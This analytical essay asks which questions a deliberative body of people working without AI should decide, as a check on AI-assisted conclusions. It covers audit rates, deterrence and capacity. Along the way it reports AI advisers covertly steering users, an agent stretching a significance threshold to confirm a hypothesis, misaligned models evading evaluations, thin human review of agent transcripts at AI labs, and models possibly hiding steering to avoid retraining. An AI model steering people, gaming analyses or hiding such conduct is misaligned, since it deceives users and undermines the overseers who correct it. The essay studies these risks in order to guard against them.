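# Which questions an unassisted deliberative body should decide

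## What is an unassisted deliberative body, and what would it protect against?

An unassisted deliberative body is a group of people who deliberate and decide without using AI systems. In a future where people reach most moral and political conclusions with the help of AI advisers, a society could keep such a body as a check on everyone else. The body would examine *assisted conclusions*, which are judgements that people reach with substantial help from an AI adviser. If an adviser has been nudging everyone the same way, the body's members have a chance of noticing because they did not consult it, even if they are no wiser than the people who did.

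The closest existing practice is probably the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes how organisers poll a random, representative sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced reading, have them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. The four American polls in its dataset had between 393 and 962 participants. An unassisted body would decide questions rather than only record opinions, but it would need much the same elements. AI could influence it through the reading, the experts, or the opinions that members bring from home.

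### The long reflection

Some of the interest in getting moral conclusions right over very long periods comes from the *long reflection*, a proposed period in which humanity works out what is of value before taking irreversible steps. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. According to the *Long reflection* wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, humanity would first reduce existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing its potential) to an acceptable level, then reflect, and only then arrange the universe's resources according to its values. Ord wrote of centuries or more, and MacAskill suggested perhaps a million years in a 2018 interview. Critics doubt that anyone could postpone the irreversible decisions for that long.

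AI makes it harder for people to conduct a long reflection by reasoning among themselves without hurry, mainly because it may speed up events. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a note from the research organisation where MacAskill works, argues that if AI accelerates technological progress, people may need AI advice just to understand what is happening and to decide well. Those who rely on such advice more may also succeed more and gain outsized influence. The note concerns important decisions in general, and its author calls the conclusions very tentative, but the argument also applies to reflection on values. People who decline the help fall behind those who accept it, so reliance on AI can spread even among people who would rather think for themselves. A long reflection under those conditions would consist largely of AI-assisted conclusions,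 and its outcome would depend on the AI advisers.

### Steering and where it comes from

*Steering* means moving people's conclusions toward an end they did not choose and would not endorse if they saw how it was done. Much influence is not steering. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a senator's aide asks an AI which two or three of about a dozen health bills to prioritise. The senator wants bills that can pass and will be popular in her state. A bill on pandemic preparedness does poorly on both criteria but could do a great deal of good. Forethought recommends that the AI rank the bills by the senator's criteria, then raise the pandemic bill separately and explain why. If the AI instead quietly overstated the bill's chances of passing, the aide might write the same memo, but the AI would be steering the aide, even if the cause was good.

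The adviser may have aims that nobody gave it, because developers cannot yet train a model to reliably pursue the goals they intend. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that testing is becoming less able to distinguish a misaligned model (one with unintended goals) from an aligned one, partly because models have become better at recognising tests. Standard evaluations recently failed to identify models that researchers had misaligned on purpose. The report focuses on AI companies' own research, where an agent that sets the agenda could favour model designs that humans will find hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. A reviewer could mistake either choice for an ordinary judgement call.

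An adviser with no aims of its own can still serve a person's aims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that a company could tilt public contests by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every user had equal access to them. Users can slant an adviser too. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared agents' statistical work under a default prompt and under one that pressed them to confirm a hypothesis. The slanted prompt hardly changed the estimates, so anyone who checked only the coefficients would have found almost nothing wrong. But support for the hypothesis became nearly universal in one agent's written conclusions, and in one run that agent stretched the threshold for significance to fit a p-value of 0.10.

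An unassisted body would also protect against shared errors that nobody intends. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers under different descriptions of what the numbers measured. Some agents ran more analyses, or chose different specifications, until the evidence supported the conclusion that their priors (their estimates before seeing the data) favoured. If the leading models share a prior, it pushes all their users the same way, and asking a second model will not expose it. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference in how six models from six companies moved people's political views, which is reassuring only if the models' common influence is good.

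Intent matters a good deal when designing a check. An AI with its own aims, or a person using one, has a reason to keep the affected conclusions away from the checkers, whereas no one is deliberately hiding an accidental error.

### How far AI moves human judgement

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) bears most directly on advice, because its participants were experts making decisions they regarded as their own. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Russian outlet The Insider gives the details in *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory programme. This involved four choices, each between two defensible options, such as measuring productivity by harvest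 per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. A hidden coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The rules forbade the agent to mislead anyone.

The coin toss makes the result easy to interpret. Suppose an analyst working alone would pick option A with probability $p$. The agent favours A half the time and B half the time, so without any influence her choice matches the agent's with probability

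$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

whatever $p$ is. The analysts matched it 86% of the time. Assume, crudely, that a share $d$ of choices simply followed the agent and the rest ignored it. Then $d + (1-d)/2 = 0.86$, which gives $d = 0.72$, so the agent settled nearly three choices in four. When an analyst had already stated a view and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time. In explaining their choices afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes word for word, and only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from.

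The 86% figure should not be taken as the everyday rate. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and analysts lost little by giving way because both options were reasonable. The analysts who worked with AI were also faster and made fewer serious errors. But moral and political questions often involve choices between defensible options, where a reviewer cannot detect steering by looking for mistakes.

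Hackenburg and colleagues studied open persuasion in four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader (for a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment), and rated the stance again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about something non-political. The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

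| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Participants who talked to the AI also gave 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the control group did. Professional canvassers increased giving by 6.6 points.

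The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human writing speed. The limit cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasive effect for both humans and machines. Accuracy mattered less, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims ($r = 0.05$). So a body that talks at human pace may already remove much of what makes AI persuasive, though a long AI-written briefing could bring it back.

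The effects of a single conversation also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Someone who consults an adviser every day for years is in a different position, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues think the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

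A body without AI advisers may also find it easier to leave a question open, which is sometimes the right decision and seems relevant to a reflection lasting centuries. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants with no AI to ask suspended judgement 36% of the time in one study and 44% in another. Participants who could ask an AI almost never suspended judgement, and in further work the pattern held when the advice was wrong and when participants were paid for accuracy. One of the studies used trivia questions about films, which are very different from ethical questions.

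However, some evidence suggests that models do fairly well when nobody tells them to persuade. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans, assigned most of them to discuss policy proposals with one of six models from 2025, and had the rest talk to a model about travel. Earlier deliberative polls had covered the same 65 proposals. Where human deliberation had shifted average opinion, conversations with AI tended to shift it in the same direction ($p = 0.02$ for questions on US politics, $p = 0.01$ for questions on chatbots), and the travel conversations showed no such pattern. But deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 on a ten-point scale, while the AI conversations left it unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues also caution that AI conversations may work through a different mechanism than deliberation, even when they shift opinion in the same direction.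 And even if the directions tend to match across the 65 proposals, a model could still push opinion the wrong way on any one of them.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that AI advice moderated individual choices. Across 30 decision settings and 1,500 participants, it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, even though the model flattered them and offered more considerations on their side. Most of the experts they surveyed had predicted the opposite. Serious problems also look rare in ordinary use. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 and found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in roughly 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a million conversations would still include about 770 such cases.

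The case for an unassisted body is therefore that it provides insurance, even if today's advisers don't mislead most people. This case requires only that an adviser that favors one side, for whatever reason, can greatly change the views of experts and voters without their noticing. The experiments support that reasonably well.

### What "unassisted" can mean

On the weakest reading, "unassisted" means that members consult no AI system while they deliberate. A society can enforce this in much the same way as it enforces exam rules or isolates a jury, by controlling devices and contact for a fixed time. It should not rely on members' word, because most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did not mention the agent when they explained their choices, and a member who asked a chatbot overnight might sincerely present its argument as her own. The rule is much harder to enforce if members deliberate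 from home.

A stricter reading also excludes AI-written briefings, because whoever drafts the options has much of the power over the choice. Pistillo and colleagues cite a result from the economics of organisations that principals with formal authority to approve recommendations tend to ratify what their agents prepare. A body that met in isolation to discuss an AI's summary of the arguments would still be assisted. Enforcement has to happen during drafting, with known authors writing under supervision, because reading the finished text is a poor way to detect AI use. Scientific peer review already struggles to catch AI-generated material with invented citations. Supervision covers only the drafters, though, and the books and studies they draw on may have been produced with a good deal of help from AI.

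The strictest reading of "unassisted" would require that AI had never influenced the members' views, even indirectly, and no institution could enforce that. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and campaigns reportedly use it to hold text conversations with voters. Nobody can say what a given member would have believed without this influence. Recruiting only people who have never used AI would make the body unrepresentative, and it would still fail because AI can influence those people through the news and their friends. A period of isolation before deliberation might help a little, since the effect of a single conversation fades quickly.

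So an enforceable body does its work without AI, but it still depends on common opinion, which AI may already have influenced. It should be good at catching a slanted analysis, a rigged set of options or a flood of one-sided claims on a particular question. It will be much worse at catching an error that nearly everyone has come to believe, because its members will believe it too.

### Jurisdiction

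People who deliberate at human speed can examine only a tiny share of what others conclude with AI help. They might examine 100 questions in a year that produces 1,000,000 assisted conclusions. A body's *jurisdiction* is the range of questions it may decide, and a *jurisdiction rule* sets that range. Jurisdiction is separate from how binding the body's rulings are. A court may bind everyone on a narrow range of questions, while a citizens' assembly may take up any subject but only advise. The main candidate rules are to select assisted conclusions at random, to take the questions with the highest stakes, to take those whose consequences nobody can undo, and to reserve whole subjects, such as basic values, for the body.

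## How many questions could such a body decide?

Nobody has counted the moral and political conclusions that people reach with AI help. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, use *delegation* only for cases where someone uses an AI's recommendation or framing in a consequential decision with little independent checking. They conclude that the evidence is too thin to tell how common this is, since most studies measure what people intend to do or report doing. A count would also depend on what qualifies as AI help, such as whether to include a voter who asks a chatbot for background on a tax proposal and then makes up her own mind.

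The available figures come from software companies and AI developers, which keep counts of computer code, transcripts of AI agents at work, and mathematical proofs. These stand-ins help show how people who check AI output cope when there is much more of it. They are a poor guide to how hard each item is to check, because code has to run and a computer can verify a formal proof, while no such test exists for a conclusion about euthanasia or immigration.

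### What happens to reviewers when output grows

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they each completed. (A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.) They reached the target ten months later, when the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

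The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a review comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved without a comment stayed at about 50%.

Multiplying those shares by the growth in volume shows where the reviewers' effort went. Reviews with a comment grew by a factor of roughly

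$$3.1 \times \frac{0.21}{0.39} \approx 1.7,$$

which is only slightly more than the growth in reviewers. Silent approvals grew about threefold, in line with the volume of code. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. So careful attention grew roughly as fast as the company added people, and much of the extra work got an approval and nothing else.

Engineers reversed merged changes no more often than before, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. They caution that this measure misses slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. Moral and political conclusions mostly lack this kind of feedback. When a society adopts a mistaken view of what it owes to future generations, there is no immediate failure, like a program crash, to reveal the mistake.

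AI output may take more human effort per item, too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. An unassisted body that had to decide everything sent to it would probably keep up by deliberating less on each question, so it should have a firm cap on the number of decisions it makes a year.

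The gap is much wider inside the AI companies. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or some 21,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flagged one or two in every thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Both news reports draw on Anthropic's own post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

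Pistillo and colleagues combine these rates with another figure from Anthropic's reporting, roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week. If those were one or two in every thousand, the total was between

$$\frac{100{,}000}{0.002} = 50 \text{ million} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{100{,}000}{0.001} = 100 \text{ million}$$

transcripts a week, of which people read between 0.00005% and 0.0001%. The more cautious headline figure that Pistillo and colleagues give, under 0.01% of agent activity, also fits OpenAI. Its March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents implies that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of their work for review.

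Most of those transcripts are presumably routine, so people don't need to read them all. But people read only about one in 2,000 of the flagged ones, after software had chosen and summarised them. Neither company has published a test of how well its human reviewers do at this stage, such as whether they catch deliberately planted flaws. At the normal rate, reviewers would also need 100 weeks to clear 5,000 flags from a single incident, although they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

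Reading time sometimes overstates the work of checking an AI's result. To resolve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. They generated 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), which Pistillo and colleagues equate to some 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading. That seems about right, since at three quarters of a word per token, 240 words a minute and 1,800 working hours a year, the reading would take about 3,800 years. But nobody has to read all that to trust the result, because a computer verified the proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) accompanied the release of 722 more manuscripts, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians have to work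 through those themselves, as people must with every moral or political argument.

Slow human checks also create pressure to remove them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, under which the stages of a process that remain slow limit the gain from speeding up the others. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic finding that Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Doubling the AI's speed would shorten such a session by only 10%, while removing the wait would make it five times as fast. If an unassisted body held up decisions for months, the people waiting would have a similar incentive to narrow its jurisdiction.

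### What one question costs

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, which had 99 randomly chosen members and a chair, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. That is about 1,000 person-days for one question, though an unusually contentious one. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people for seven sessions of about three days each between October 2019 and June 2020, or about 3,150 person-days. It cost about €5.4 million, including travel, hotels, experts and staff, which is roughly €1,700 per person-day.

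These assemblies were not unusually slow. In 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a survey of nearly 300 deliberative processes. Citizens' assemblies averaged about 90 members and 19 days of meetings. Citizens' juries, a smaller format for narrower questions, averaged about 34 members and four days.

The number of questions a body decides depends on how they are counted. The French convention had a single task, to work out how France could fairly cut its emissions by at least 40% by 2030, and it produced 149 proposals. It cost €5.4 million for the one question, or about €36,000 per proposal. A body could appear far more productive just by dividing its subjects more finely.

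Juries of ordinary people already decide far more cases than this. The National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, estimated in a survey published in 2007 that the United States held roughly 150,000 jury trials a year. More recent numbers are lower, but even a third of that would be 500 times the 100 decisions assumed for the unassisted body. Jurors have an easier task in one respect, because a judge explains the law to them and they decide whether the evidence supports a defined charge or claim, not what the law ought to be. A jury-sized panel might handle a moral or political question in a few days if it depends mainly on disputed facts. A question about how to weigh the interests of animals against those of people probably needs longer.

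### Would more panels solve the problem?

The jury figures suggest that capacity is not fixed. If a country ran 1,000 panels of 50 people in parallel, each meeting for 20 days a year, they would take up a million person-days a year and cost about €1.7 billion at the French rate. The number of decisions they could make would depend on how long they spent on each one.

| Time per question | Decisions a year | Share of 1,000,000 conclusions | Cost per decision |
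|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days (a typical citizens' jury) | 5,000 | 0.5% | €340,000 |
| 10 days (Ireland on abortion) | 2,000 | 0.2% | €850,000 |
| 20 days (roughly France on climate) | 1,000 | 0.1% | €1,700,000 |

A rich country could afford this, and local panels would probably cost less than a national convention with hotel rooms, so the body's capacity is partly a political choice. But even the quickest version leaves 995,000 conclusions unexamined. Examining all of them at four days each would require 10 million people to serve for 20 days a year, at a cost of €340 billion. The number of conclusions may also grow. If it grew as fast as the pull requests at the software company, which roughly tripled in a year, the share examined would fall back to its starting level about three and a half years after a move from 100 decisions to 5,000.

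Panels would also contradict each other. Suppose that, after deliberating, 55% of the population would favour one answer to a question and 45% the other. If each panel is a random sample of 50 people who vote independently, about 20% of panels will have a majority for the less popular answer, and another 9% will tie. Doubling the panels to 100 members only lowers the 20% to about 13%, and getting it down to about 1% would take around 540 members. Real members influence each other, so these figures are only a guide, but two towns could easily get opposite rulings on the same close question.

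Courts handle conflicting rulings through precedent and appeals. An appeals panel that settles conflicts between 1,000 others would again have too many cases and too little time. Precedent works better, but members would have to find the relevant rulings among thousands of earlier ones, and an AI search tool would count as assistance. A society could instead give the same question to several panels and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the answer is uncertain. That seems sensible for the most important questions, though using ten panels per question cuts the number of decisions to a tenth.

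Adding panels doesn't supply more experts or more people to write the briefings. If two people need a month to write a briefing without AI, 5,000 questions a year require more than 800 full-time writers, and someone has to make sure they don't use AI. Organisers would also have to keep the 50,000 members away from chatbots while they deliberate. Hard questions would strain these arrangements most. Although a thousand panels can each take a separate question, they can't divide up a single question about the moral status of animals and then add together their answers.

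Parallel work also doesn't make any single decision faster. The French convention took about nine months. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run until 2.5 hours after that. A deliberative body of any size can't respond within minutes or hours. It can decide in advance what should happen in such cases, or judge afterwards whether people handled them well.

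### The running example and three tests

The rest of the analysis keeps the round numbers of 1,000,000 assisted conclusions and 100 decisions a year. If 50 members each spent four days on a question, the body would need 20,000 person-days and about €34 million a year. At 20 days per question, it would cost €170 million a year.

The assumed figure of one million may well be low. The study of Claude.ai mentioned earlier covered about 1.5 million conversations from a single week. If 1% of those led to a moral or political conclusion, weekly samples of that size would yield 780,000 conclusions a year from one company's chatbot. The body would examine one conclusion in 10,000, or 0.01%. That is the upper limit Pistillo and colleagues give for human review of AI agents, and at least 100 times the share they calculate for Anthropic.

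The ratio overstates the problem in one way, because many conclusions answer the same question. If 3,000 hospitals each use an AI adviser to decide how to ration a scarce drug, one decision by the body could guide all of them. If the questions are well chosen, 100 decisions might cover many more than 100 conclusions. But somebody has to judge which cases are alike, and people who want to escape a ruling will insist that their cases are different.

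Even with 5,000 decisions a year, then, some rule must determine which questions the body gets. Three tests help to compare the candidates.

**The harm test** asks whether a rule sends the body the questions where steering would do most harm. For a question $i$, let $p_i$ be the probability that someone or something has steered the conclusion, $h_i$ the harm if the steered conclusion stands, and $d_i$ the chance that the body would notice and correct it. The expected benefit of a docket $D$ (the list of questions the body takes up) is

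$$\sum_{i \in D} p_i \, h_i \, d_i.$$

An ideal rule would pick the 100 questions with the largest products. Nobody knows these numbers, so every practical rule relies on something easier to observe. Under the formula, the most important questions are not necessarily the best ones to send. A question with a potential harm of 1,000 units and a 0.1% chance of steering has an expected harm of 1, while a question with a potential harm of 10 and a 50% chance has an expected harm of 5. The last term also matters, because the body is bad at noticing errors that its own members share.

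A rule passes the **load test** if the number of questions it selects fits the body's capacity. In the running example, a rule can select at most 0.01% of conclusions. Even a rule that selected 1% would send the body 10,000 questions a year, which would take it a century to decide. The load also has to fit in a bad year, when a crisis or a deliberate flood of cases raises the numbers. If a rule selects 300 questions and the body can decide only 100, someone has to choose among them, and that person's preferences then help determine which questions the body decides.

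**The evasion test** measures what someone would have to do or give up to keep a particular question away from the body. If he only has to describe the question differently, evasion takes almost no effort. If he has to change the decision itself, for instance by giving up part of what he wanted, the rule has already limited the damage. The difficulty of evasion has to be weighed against the gain, so a rule that deters a local official may not deter a government or a large company. The difficulty of getting a question onto the docket matters too, because someone could add trivial questions to delay an opponent or to use up places that a more dangerous question would have taken.

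## Would reviewing a random sample be enough?

In a random audit, organisers keep a register of assisted conclusions, draw 100 of the 1,000,000 entries by lottery each year, and ask the body to decide those questions afresh. The *audit rate*, the share of conclusions selected for review, is then 0.01%. To remain unassisted, the body would have to reach its own answer before seeing the assisted one.

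The great advantage of this rule is that nobody chooses the cases. Other rules need someone to judge whether a question is important, irreversible or about basic values, and anyone who can influence that judgement can keep a question away from the body. A fair lottery requires no such judgement. Organisers also draw only as many cases as the body can decide, so it isn't overloaded even in a crisis. And a random sample gives a fair picture of how well assisted conclusions are going in general, which a selection of important or suspicious cases can't do.

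### What 100 cases can reveal

Let $q$ be the share of conclusions that someone or something has steered. A single random draw misses them with probability $1-q$, and $n$ draws all miss them with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of drawing at least one steered conclusion is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If 1% of conclusions are steered, a random sample of 100 includes at least one with probability $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. But if only 100 conclusions in a million are steered, the chance falls to about 1%.

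The body also has to recognise a steered conclusion when it reviews one, which is hard if the adviser only tipped a choice between two defensible options. If it recognises steering with probability $r$, then $rq$ replaces $q$ in the formula. With $r = 0.3$, the 63% falls to 26%. The 30% is an assumption, but a society could measure the real figure by planting test cases. The table also includes a docket of 5,000 questions, roughly what 1,000 panels could manage at four days per question.

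| Share steered | 100 cases, always recognised | 100 cases, recognised 30% of the time | 5,000 cases, recognised 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (10,000 conclusions) | 63% | 26% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% (1,000 conclusions) | 10% | 3% | 78% |
| 0.01% (100 conclusions) | 1% | 0.3% | 14% |

A clean sample is weak evidence that few conclusions were steered. If 3% were steered, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time. If the body finds no steering in a year's sample, the true share could therefore be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 conclusions, by the usual 95% standard. If the body recognises only 30% of steering, the number could be nearly 100,000. Ten clean years would cut these upper limits to a tenth, provided the advisers and the people using them had stayed much the same, which seems unlikely.

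Even a successful audit directly corrects very little. If 1% of conclusions are steered, a sample of 100 will contain one of them on average, and the other 9,999 steered conclusions will stand. A random sample also does badly on the harm test, because most of the 100 questions will be minor and the body will spend about €340,000 on each. Random audits are worth that much only if finding a steered conclusion leads to further action, such as an investigation of the adviser responsible, or if the prospect of review discourages steering.

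### Deterrence and penalties

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an economics paper from 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more benefit from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Applied to steering, let $g$ be the gain from one steered conclusion, $a$ the audit rate, $r$ the chance that the body recognises the steering and $F$ the penalty. Someone who cares only about average returns will refrain if

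$$a \, r \, F > g.$$

With an audit rate of 0.01%, the penalty has to be more than 10,000 times the gain, even if the body always recognises steering when it audits. A company that could make €100,000 by steering a council's choice of contractor would have to face a fine of over €1 billion, or over €3.3 billion if the body recognises steering only 30% of the time.

Becker showed that if offenders are neutral about risk, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing them more harshly. But he also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of conviction deters more than the size of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like taking risks, so a tiny chance of an enormous fine would deter them less than multiplying the chance by the fine suggests. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict if the punishment is far out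 of proportion to the case.

Random audit deters a company that steers conclusions on a large scale much better than it deters one official who wants one decision. If a company steers 10,000 conclusions, the body has a 63% chance of drawing at least one, so a penalty of 1.6 times the company's *total* gain would be enough. If the body recognizes 30% of the steered conclusions it draws, the penalty would have to be about four times the total gain. Regulators impose fines of that kind in other areas. Someone would have to trace the other 9,999 conclusions, or at least estimate what they were worth, but investigators would know where to look once one had been found.

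It is less clear what would penalize the AI itself. A language model has no money to lose, but its developer can retrain it, limit the subjects it advises on, or withdraw it. A model whose aims reach beyond the current conversation might steer less to avoid these measures, or it might steer just as much and hide it better. The measures would not deter a model without such aims. Withdrawal would still be useful because the same model advises many people, so detecting one case of steering could prevent thousands more. But those people would also lose an adviser they rely on, and they would probably press the government to keep it.

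The threat of fines, liability or losing a licence gives developers a reason to test their models for bias, although they may still miss a bias they never intended. The obvious penalty for a user who slants an adviser is to overturn the decision he obtained.

All of these penalties require the body to tell steering from honest disagreement. Suppose it recognizes 30% of steered conclusions and wrongly suspects 5% of honest ones. In a sample of 100 with one steered conclusion, it would raise on average about five false alarms and 0.3 correct ones, so more than nine in ten of its suspicions would be wrong. A single adverse finding is enough reason to look more closely at an adviser, but not to impose a billion-euro fine.

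### Where small samples do work

In elections, a tiny sample can be enough to confirm who won among millions of ballots. A *risk-limiting audit* checks by hand whether the reported winner really won. Its risk limit is the maximum probability that the audit will accept a wrong result. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a simple version with a risk limit of 10%. Suppose a candidate reportedly received 60% of the vote. To leave a small margin for error, the auditors work with 59%. They start with a score of 1 and draw paper ballots at random. For each vote for the reported winner, they multiply the score by 1.18 (0.59 divided by 0.5, the winner's share in a tie). For each valid vote for anyone else, they multiply it by 0.82. If the score rises above 9.9, they accept the result, and if it falls below 0.011, they count every ballot.

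Fourteen ballots in a row for the winner would be enough, since $1.18^{14} \approx 10.15$. On average the audit needs about 120 ballots if the winner's true share is 60%, and 3,860 if it is 52%. The number of voters hardly affects how many ballots the audit needs. California cast 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 of them could have confirmed Barack Obama's victory there.

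The California audit needs so few ballots because it only checks who won. With Obama on 61.1%, machines would have had to misread roughly 1.5 million votes to hide a defeat, and errors on that scale show up quickly in a random sample. Likewise, the 100 cases a body can examine would be quite informative if a society only wanted to know whether most assisted conclusions were sound. But the audit would almost certainly miss 100 misread ballots. That wouldn't matter in the election, whereas 100 steered conclusions could matter a great deal, because one of them might be a decision to go to war.

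Election auditors have other advantages. They agree on rules for reading a ballot before they start, whereas people who reread a moral argument may never agree on the right answer. They also have a manifest, which lists how many ballots each box holds, and they can compare its total with the official count. Lindeman and Stark warn that without strong evidence that the ballots are complete and unaltered, the audit "might be mere theater". If the sample leaves auditors in doubt, they can count every ballot, but the unassisted body can't review everything.

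A checker who samples ten lines of an ordinary thousand-page mathematical proof will probably miss a single false step. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that anyone with an ordinary proof can rewrite it as a *probabilistically checkable proof*. The rewriting spreads any error across the whole text, so a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits.

For example, a simple code takes a three-bit message and records, for each of the eight possible subsets of its bits (including the empty one), whether the subset contains an odd number of ones. Changing one bit of the message changes exactly four of the eight entries, so a reader who compares a random entry with the correct version will notice the change half the time. Probabilistically checkable proofs combine codes like this with tests that the text follows the code and that the encoded proof obeys the rules of logic.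 If each round of checking catches a false proof with probability one half, 20 rounds will miss it less than once in a million times.

The method needs a formal language in which each step is either valid or invalid. Nobody can express a moral judgement in such a language without first settling its premises, which are usually what people disagree about. An adviser can also steer a decision by choosing which true considerations to mention, and then there may be no invalid step for the code to spread. The weakest point of a lawyer's brief or a policy memo is in one place, so a reader who samples other pages will miss it.

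### What happened when governments tried audits

Experiments with government audits give a better idea of how people respond to the threat of review. The best-known, *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with public money. Some villages, chosen at random, learned before construction that government auditors would certainly come. The others kept the usual chance of an audit, about 4%. After construction, engineers dug samples out of the roads, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent.

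In the villages with the normal audit risk, about 28% of the road money was missing, compared with about 19% in the villages that expected an audit. Across his different estimates, Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points. Even when an audit was certain, villages still lost most of the money they would otherwise have lost. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but these were mostly procedural, such as a missing receipt, and seldom proved theft. The body would probably face the same difficulty, since it may find a one-sided argument in an assisted conclusion but be unable to show that anyone meant to mislead.

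The audits also seem to have changed how officials took their benefits. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in the others, and relatives of village government members were eight points more likely. About 30% of households had such work overall. The auditors checked accounts and construction, but not who got the jobs. Olken regards the increase as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one form of corruption with another, but allows that they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well. Advisers and their users could make a similar switch if they learned what the body looks for, such as steering through emphasis if it checks facts.

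The effect of a 100% audit rate is weak evidence of what a low rate would do. Brazil provides evidence about low rates, because its federal government began choosing municipalities for audit by public lottery in 2003. On average, a municipality had a 1.3% chance of selection in each draw and a 9% to 26% chance over a mayor's term, depending on the state. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors then spent one or two weeks examining how each selected municipality had used federal money.

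In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. The lottery chose both groups, so they differed only by chance. Auditors found 8% less corruption in the previously audited municipalities, and a past audit made later legal action, such as a police operation or a conviction, 20% more likely. The 8% doesn't include any effect the lottery had on all municipalities. Corruption also fell by 7.5% when a neighbouring municipality was audited, if there were local media to report it. Using a model fitted to the data, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the reduction to mayors' fear of legal consequences.

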